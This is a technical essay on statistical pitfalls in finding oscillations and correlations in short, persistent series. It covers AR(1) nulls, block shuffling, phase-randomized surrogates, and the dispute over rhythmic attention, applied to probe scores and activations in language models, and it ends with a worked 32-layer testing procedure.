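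The same argument applies to plots that show a probe score next to a model's behavior over a conversation. For example, the score from a frustration probe might rise over 40 turns while the model's replies get shorter. The two may correlate at −0.8 only because both change as the context fills up. Running several conversations makes it possible to test whether the probe scores from one conversation predict reply lengths in that conversation better than in the others. If scores and reply lengths only follow the same trend in every conversation, scores from one conversation will predict reply lengths in another just as well.

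Harris describes this test for recording sessions and recommends using at least five, which allow at least 120 pairings. Three conversations allow only six, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6. A significant result does not prove causation, since a rude user could both raise the probe score and shorten the replies.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report a correlation that needs such a check. They studied long conversations among three agents with no assigned topic. In Llama 3 8B, they measured how strongly some attention heads retrieved earlier wording and how strongly those heads promoted it as the next output. The two measures had a correlation of 0.62 across rounds ($p = 0.0033$).

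That p-value comes from the standard test, which assumes the 20 points are independent. If both series were AR(1) noise with $\phi = 0.5$, the 20 points would be equivalent to about 12 independent points, and the p-value would be about 0.03. At $\phi = 0.8$ they would be equivalent to about four, and the correlation would not be significant. Retrieval also increased over the conversation, so a shared trend could contribute to the correlation. A comparison of individual events is more convincing. In 759 cases where the heads could repeat an earlier sequence, the model ranked the repeated token first 61% of the time and usually scored it well above matched alternatives.

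### Runs as the sample

More turns do not make up for a lack of independent runs. Suppose there are $R$ runs with $m$ measurements each, and any two measurements from the same run have correlation $\rho$ because each run settles on its own topic or style. The variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

As $m$ grows, the second term vanishes but the first remains. With $\rho = 0.5$, even infinitely long conversations leave half the variance that $R$ single measurements would have, and only more runs can reduce it further.

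Kong and colleagues tested 13 kinds of changes intended to make the conversations more varied, such as a higher sampling temperature or a mix of models. For most conditions they ran each model three times for 200 rounds and divided each run into 20 intervals of ten rounds. Many of the error bars in their plots treat these 60 intervals as independent. If intervals from the same run have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, these bars would be about 3.2 times too narrow. A 95% interval based on three run averages also needs a multiplier of 4.3, rather than the 1.96 used in the plots, because three values give a poor estimate of their own spread.

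The study's regressions use a more careful method, with standard errors that allow for correlation within each run. But for differences between runs, they use each pair of runs as a separate cluster. The three runs make three pairs, and each run belongs to two of them, so the pairs are not independent.

None of the 13 changes reliably increased the variety of meaning within a conversation. The narrow error bars make false positives more likely, so they cannot explain the lack of a reliable increase. A bigger concern is that three runs per condition can easily miss a moderate improvement. Reinforcement learning for diversity increased the differences between runs, but only because each run degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

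Kong and colleagues based their main finding on 15 runs of 1,000 rounds, three for each of five models. The cosine distance between the meaning of the first ten rounds and that of the last 500 averaged 0.192, with a 95% interval of 0.165 to 0.220. This interval matches the formula for 15 independent values, so the run was the unit of analysis here.

The conversations' distance from their starting point rose early and then leveled off, which Kong and colleagues interpret as part of a collapse in meaning. But the average distance of AR(1) noise from its starting value follows the same pattern, so the plateau shows that the conversations stayed within a limited range, not that the range narrowed.

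A separate measure of how varied the text was within blocks of equal length fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the conversations (95% interval 0.003 to 0.038), which is evidence of a small narrowing. The evidence that the conversations stayed within a limited range is stronger. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved 0.140 further from their starting point than the models' conversations did (95% interval 0.109 to 0.160).

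## Null models and other controls

Kong and colleagues could compare their models' conversations with real Reddit discussions. Most series from language models have no such counterpart, so the analyst has to create surrogate data for comparison. These are artificial series that keep chosen properties of the observed series and destroy the property under test. A significant result shows that the observed series has some property the surrogates lack, but a cycle is usually only one of several properties they lack.

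### What each surrogate keeps

Full shuffling puts the values in random order, which preserves their distribution. It tests the hypothesis that every order was equally likely. Persistence alone makes that hypothesis false, so short AR(1) series produce as many false cycles with this test as with a white-noise test.

Block shuffling cuts the series into blocks of $b$ values and shuffles the blocks. It tests the hypothesis that the blocks are interchangeable, with nothing connecting one block to the next. Only a fraction $1 - k/b$ of the pairs of values $k$ steps apart lie within a single block and stay together, so shuffling shrinks the autocorrelation at lag $k$ to about that fraction of its original value. Drift that lasts longer than a block therefore still causes false positives. Block shuffling can also miss a real cycle, because shuffling eight-layer blocks leaves a steady eight-layer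 cycle unchanged. In a 32-layer series, four such blocks have only 24 possible orders, so the p-value cannot fall below about 4%.

Circular shifts test whether two series are linked, such as the peaks in attention distance and influence that Li and colleagues compared. The analyst shifts one series by a random number of steps and wraps the values that fall off the end around to the start. Each series keeps its persistence, and the null hypothesis is that their relative timing is arbitrary. Circular shifts cannot test for a cycle within one series, because they leave its periodogram unchanged.

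Circular-shift tests are invalid when the series have trends. Two unrelated series of 32 values that both rise in a straight line have a correlation of 1. Shifting one of them by half its length lowers the correlation to −0.5, and no shift gives a correlation as high as the original. The test therefore returns the smallest p-value possible with 32 positions, which is 1/32, or about 3%.

A fitted AR(1) null keeps the series' mean, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation. The null hypothesis is that the series is AR(1) noise with the estimated $\phi$. Short series and measurement noise both bias this estimate downward. Suppose half the variance of a long series of probe scores comes from AR(1) noise with $\phi = 0.95$ and the other half is white noise. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then 0.475. At the slowest frequencies, the series has about 20 times the power of white noise with the same variance,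 but an AR(1) null with $\phi = 0.475$ has only 2.8 times, so ordinary drift would look like a highly significant slow cycle.

Phase randomization keeps the whole periodogram. It has three steps:

1. Compute the Fourier coefficients $X_j = A_j e^{i\theta_j}$, where $A_j$ gives the height of wave $j$ and $\theta_j$ gives its starting point.
2. Replace each $\theta_j$ with a random angle between 0 and $2\pi$. Give the matching negative frequency the opposite angle, so that the result contains only real numbers, and leave the mean unchanged.
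3. Transform back.

Phase randomization cannot test for a spectral peak, because every surrogate has the same heights $A_j$ as the data and therefore the same peaks. If the data are a pure sine wave, for example, every surrogate is a sine wave with the same period.

Phase randomization tests the hypothesis that the series is a stationary, linear process driven by Gaussian noise. Both AR(1) noise and Yule's equation, with its 12-step cycle, fit that description. The method comes from research on chaos, where analysts look for nonlinear rules behind irregular data. Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber, in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, warn that autocorrelation and chance fluctuations in small samples are easy to mistake for such rules. Phase randomization can reveal features that depend on how the series' component waves line up, such as sudden jumps or slow rises followed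 by fast falls. Mallappa used phase-randomized surrogates to show that drift alone can produce deep dips in token confidence.

The values of a phase-randomized series are roughly Gaussian, but entropy, for instance, is skewed and cannot fall below zero. The amplitude-adjusted form handles this in three steps:

1. Draw $n$ Gaussian numbers and arrange them in the same rank order as the data, so that the largest number sits where the largest value was.
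2. Randomize the phases of this Gaussian series.
3. Arrange the original values in the rank order of the result.

The surrogate then has exactly the original values and approximately the original spectrum. The hypothesis also becomes broader, because it now allows the data to be any increasing function of a Gaussian process. In short, persistent series, the surrogates' spectrum tends to be too flat, so it often needs repeated correction.

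Both forms handle drift poorly. Because the Fourier transform treats a series as repeating, every surrogate ends near where it began. A random walk that ends far from its start will look unusual next to its surrogates in any test that depends on the net change.

Simulated random walks keep the lengths of the real steps but randomize their directions, to test the null hypothesis that successive steps are unrelated. For activations, the directions should come from the real distribution of updates, because uniformly random directions would spread the walk over too many dimensions. Either a steady drift or an orbit can lead to rejection of this null. A random walk can also be too strict a null if the real series keeps returning to a stable level. On average, a random walk has about 61% of its power at a period equal to its length, so a real wave with that period and 60% of the variance would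 not stand out.

### Rhythms in human attention

Psychologists have argued since 2022 about which of these nulls suits short series. In a typical experiment, a participant watches two places on a screen. A flash draws attention to one of them, and a faint target appears after a variable delay. Researchers average accuracy at each delay to get a time series, and many have interpreted peaks in its spectrum as evidence that attention switches between objects three to eight times per second. The series in an influential 2012 study by Ayelet Landau and Pascal Fries had only about 51 values, covering 0.85 seconds.

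Researchers tested the spectral peaks by shuffling the delays among the trials and recomputing the spectrum many times. Brookshire (2022) argued in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* that this tests for any dependence of accuracy on delay, whether or not the pattern repeats. A single bump in accuracy also produces a spectral peak after the usual processing, and the position of that peak depends partly on how the analyst removes the trend.

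Brookshire then simulated 1,000 experiments for each of four kinds of accuracy data with no cycle. In the fully random case, every trial was a coin toss. In the other three, a noise series set the true accuracy at each delay for all trials. The table gives the share of experiments in which each method found a rhythm. The methods include the shuffling tests of Landau and Fries and of Ian Fiebelkorn and colleagues, surrogates from a fitted AR(1) model, and the climate method of Mann and Lees.

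| True accuracy | Shuffling, Landau and Fries | Shuffling, Fiebelkorn | AR(1) surrogates | Mann and Lees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 8.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| White noise | 21.9% | 47.0% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | 22.6% | 73.8% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Random walk | 46.0% | 83.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

These tests shuffled single trials before averaging, which flattened the accuracy curve that the trials shared. This explains the white-noise row, which may be surprising because shuffling white noise gives more white noise. The same thing happens when entropy is averaged by token position over 100 rollouts and the surrogates are built by shuffling each rollout separately. If the rollouts share any pattern, such as high entropy at the start, the real average will vary more across positions than the surrogate averages.

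Brookshire also reanalyzed four published studies, which had reported significant rhythms in 11 of 23 tests. None of the 23 tests was significant with either alternative method.

These negative results are hard to interpret because the alternative methods miss many real rhythms. In Brookshire's simulations, these methods detected few rhythms that were slower than 4 cycles per second or had a swing in accuracy below 20 percentage points. At 4 cycles per second, a 0.85-second series holds only 3.4 cycles. A longer series helps the Mann–Lees method, but doubling the length raised the false-positive rate of the AR(1) surrogates to 22%. One likely reason is that averages of hits and misses contain measurement noise, which an AR(1) model cannot separate from the underlying random walk.

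### The replies, and where the dispute stands

Re, Tosato, Landau, Fries and colleagues replied in *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, objecting that Brookshire had used a single noise series as the true accuracy for every trial and participant. AR(1) noise has no spectral peak on average, but a single series often has several. If all trials share that series, adding trials makes its peaks more significant, which should not happen with noise. When they drew a new noise series for each trial, or even just for each participant, the false-positive rates of all the methods fell close to 5%.

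This objection matters if people's attention fluctuates irregularly in a different way on each trial, but less so if a flash has the same irregular effect every time, as Brookshire suspects. Layer-by-layer averages in a transformer are closer to Brookshire's simulation, since all prompts share the same weights. Averaging 1,000 prompts gives a more precise estimate of any irregular shape they share, but doesn't make that shape more periodic.

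Re and colleagues accept that rejecting the null hypothesis of "no temporal structure" does not establish a rhythm. In their view, shuffling correctly tests whether accuracy is time-locked to the flash, but determining whether the time-locked pattern is periodic requires examining the shape of the whole spectrum.

They also criticized the alternatives. Brookshire's AR(1) surrogates could contain accuracies below 0 or above 1, and correcting this raised the method's false-positive rate from 3% to 8%. In simulations of a 4-per-second rhythm with swings of 10 to 30 percentage points, both alternative methods detected the rhythm less than half the time. Fiebelkorn's reply, *There Is More Evidence of Rhythmic Attention* (2023), raised the same concern about lost sensitivity. It also pointed to evidence other than behavioral studies, such as brain recordings. That evidence doesn't depend on shuffling,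 but it doesn't show that the published behavioral peaks are real.

In *Detecting behavioural oscillations with increased sensitivity*, Harris and Beale tried to recover the lost sensitivity. They fitted an AR(1) model to each participant separately, subtracted the average surrogate spectrum from the real one, and tested whether the differences were positive across participants. With ten simulated participants, this method detected a rhythm with a 15-point swing 90% of the time. Brookshire's version needed a swing of about 50 points within each participant. Three of the four published datasets were suitable for reanalysis, and 5 of 20 tests were significant, compared with one expected by chance.

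That comparison with chance assumes that the test has the right false-positive rate. In *Detecting behavioural oscillations with increased sensitivity*, Harris and Beale simulated an independent curve for each participant. A reviewer pointed out that these simulations could not show what happens when participants share an irregular curve, so eLife's assessment calls the evidence incomplete.

Suppose all participants share one AR(1) curve and have little noise of their own. At any given frequency, the curve's amplitude then exceeds the surrogates' average for either everyone or no one. It does so for everyone with probability $e^{-\pi/4}$, or 46%, and with enough participants the test will then give a false positive. Correcting for the number of frequencies doesn't solve this, because the p-values keep shrinking as participants are added. Real participants share only part of their curves,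 so the true rate is between 5% and 46%. Brookshire's test avoids the problem by treating the averaged curve as a single observation, which is also why adding participants barely improves its sensitivity.

The latest study, *Robust evidence for theta-band rhythmicity in behavior across two dense-sampling datasets* (Xu, Badaya and colleagues, 2026), applies the participant-level test to accuracy and response times at 11 delays, 50 milliseconds apart. In an older dataset with 34 participants, 5 of 8 combinations of measure and condition had a significant rhythm between 3.75 and 7.5 cycles per second. In a new dataset with 26 participants, 2 of 6 did. An earlier finding that the rhythm slows in harder tasks reappeared in the older dataset but not in the new one.

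All five significant results in the older dataset included the lowest frequency tested, which completes only about two cycles over the series. A dip and recovery shared across participants could account for much of these results. The second dataset is useful independent evidence but does not rule out this explanation.

Other recent studies, including *Mixed evidence for the rhythmicity of auditory perceptual judgements in humans*, do not settle the question. *Attention rhythmically samples multi-feature objects in working memory* used both shuffling and AR(1) tests. Its main rhythm, at 4 to 5 cycles per second, passed both, although some other peaks failed the AR(1) test. Both sides now accept that shuffling cannot distinguish a rhythm from other structure. They still disagree about how much of the structure is rhythmic, and simulating the participant-level test with shared irregular curves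 would help to resolve this.

### A permutation test that a random walk fails

The permutation test for PCA suggested in reply to Vaintrob's post has the same flaw, because it would almost always reject the hypothesis of random data when given a pure random walk. In a walk of 32 steps in 4,096 dimensions, the first component explains about 61% of the variance. Shuffling each coordinate separately removes all correlation over time, which leaves 31 components with about 3% each, though chance variation raises the largest to about 4%. With 999 permutations, the p-value would therefore be 1 in 1,000, the smallest possible.

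The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the coordinates are in random order, but that hypothesis was never plausible for a running sum such as the residual stream. In simulated random walks, the first component would also explain about 61% of the variance, so the result would no longer look like a discovery.

### Controls that only a model allows

Researchers can rerun a language model, retrain it or alter it partway through a computation. This allows controls that surrogate data cannot provide.

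An untrained network with the same architecture shows which patterns come from the architecture alone. Cagnetta and Acevedo found persistent activations before training, and Blayney and colleagues found oscillations in some randomly initialized blocks. A pattern that appears only after training is not necessarily a cycle, because training also changes the size and persistence of activations. The trained network therefore still has to be compared with a null model that has matching persistence.

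Shuffling the text tests whether a pattern depends on word order, but like shuffling activations, it removes every kind of order at once. Reversing the text is more selective because it keeps the spacing between tokens. A newline that occurs every 13 tokens still does so in reverse, and fixed properties such as word length keep the same periodogram. A 13-token rhythm that survives reversal therefore probably comes from that spacing and not from how the model processes sentences. Both controls make the text much less probable, which raises surprisal throughout, so comparisons should rely more on the pattern than on the level of surprisal.

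An analyst can test whether a rhythm in one rollout recurs by sampling more rollouts from the same prompt. The sampling must be random, because a model that always picks the most probable token will usually repeat the same rollout. The analyst should compare the rollouts' spectra and not just average the series, because waves with the same period can start at different tokens and cancel in the average. A rhythm that recurs may still come from the prompt, for example if it asks for a numbered list, so the analyst should also check whether the rhythm appears with other prompts.

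Interventions can show whether an oscillation affects anything. They need a control like Park and Rusch's, an equally large change in a non-oscillating direction, because any disturbance of that size might lower accuracy. Another test is to change the supposed cause of a cycle, such as the repeating digits given to the parity model of Kaissis and colleagues. In looped models, the Jacobian also predicts an oscillation's period near a fixed point, without the need to compute a spectrum.

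A study of brain recordings shows how several such controls can work together. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, used activations from eight small language models to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech or watching films. Both kinds of series drift, so successful prediction could be a nonsense correlation. Jia therefore compared the real activations with nine kinds of control:

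| Control | What could explain the prediction if the control does as well |
|---|---|
| Simple features such as word rate and loudness | Basic properties of the speech |
| Random features of equal dimension | The number of predictors |
| Random features with matched autocorrelation | Drift in both series |
| Circular shifts | Structure that does not depend on exact timing |
| Context reset at each sentence | The current sentence alone |
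| Reversed context | Words without their normal order |
| Shuffled tokens | Words without any order |
| Shuffled blocks within a story | Local structure only |
| Permuted layer labels | Something common to all layers |

Activations predicted brain activity better than chance in most summaries. But they met a stricter criterion, beating the matched controls as well, in only 67 of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and measure (16%). If the real activations were interchangeable with all nine controls, they would come first about 10% of the time. The combinations also overlap, so the count alone is modest evidence that the activations contribute something specific. Averages by participant showed an advantage in some places, but not uniformly.

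Jia also lists the evidence that each kind of claim requires. A claim that a model predicts brain activity requires only accuracy on new data, while a claim that brains and models share a computation requires removing that computation from the model and finding a selective loss. A similar list for oscillations would separate the claims that the series has structure, that the structure is periodic, and that the model uses the period.

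### A worked procedure for 32 values

Suppose an analyst measures a probe score at each of 32 layers, averages it over 200 prompts and sees a wave about eight layers long. The following steps test whether the wave is more than persistent noise.

1. **Fix the statistic.** Write down the whole analysis before looking at the data that will test it. Here the analyst subtracts a fitted line, computes the periodogram and divides it by the spectrum of a fitted AR(1) model. The statistic is the largest ratio among the six frequencies with periods from 4 to 10.7 layers. Longer periods have fewer than three cycles, and detrending can produce them.

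2. **Pass surrogates through the whole pipeline.** Estimate $\phi$ and correct it for the short series, which turns an estimate of about 0.7 into 0.8. Generate 1,999 AR(1) series of 32 values, then detrend each one, refit its model and find its largest ratio. If 59 of them match or exceed the real ratio, the p-value is $(1+59)/(1+1{,}999)$, or 3%. Repeat this with other plausible values of $\phi$ and with random walks, and report the largest p-value. If the real series came from PCA, the surrogates must start as high-dimensional vectors and go through PCA too.

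3. **Correct for the search.** Taking the largest ratio in every surrogate corrects for the six frequencies automatically. With a known background, the 5% threshold would be about 4.8 times the average, compared with 3 for a single frequency. If the analyst also tried three probes and two ways of detrending, each surrogate needs the same six attempts, and only its best result counts.

4. **Plant a known oscillation.** Add an eight-layer sine wave to new surrogates and count how often the procedure finds it. For $\phi = 0.8$ and a known background, a wave half as high as the noise's standard deviation would pass about 30% of the time. At 0.8 standard deviations it would pass about 80% of the time, and at one standard deviation 96%. Fitting the background will lower these figures, as will a period that does not fit evenly into 32 layers.

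5. **Confirm on new runs.** Keep the eight-layer period and test only that frequency. The threshold drops to 3, and a wave of 0.8 standard deviations would then pass about 93% of the time.

The surrogates in this procedure represent the averaged series, not single prompts. New prompts can show that the shape is stable, but any irregularities in the weights will affect their results too. Retraining the model from different initial weights and repeating the test gives better confirmation. If the two models' irregularities are independent, persistent noise would pass both tests about once in 400 attempts.

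Interpreting a negative result requires knowing how often the procedure detects a planted wave. If it detects a wave of the claimed height only 30% of the time, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Longer waves are harder to detect. Even if the search included 16-layer periods, it would detect a wave as high as the noise's standard deviation only about 40% of the time, because the AR(1) noise has three times as much power at that period as at eight layers.
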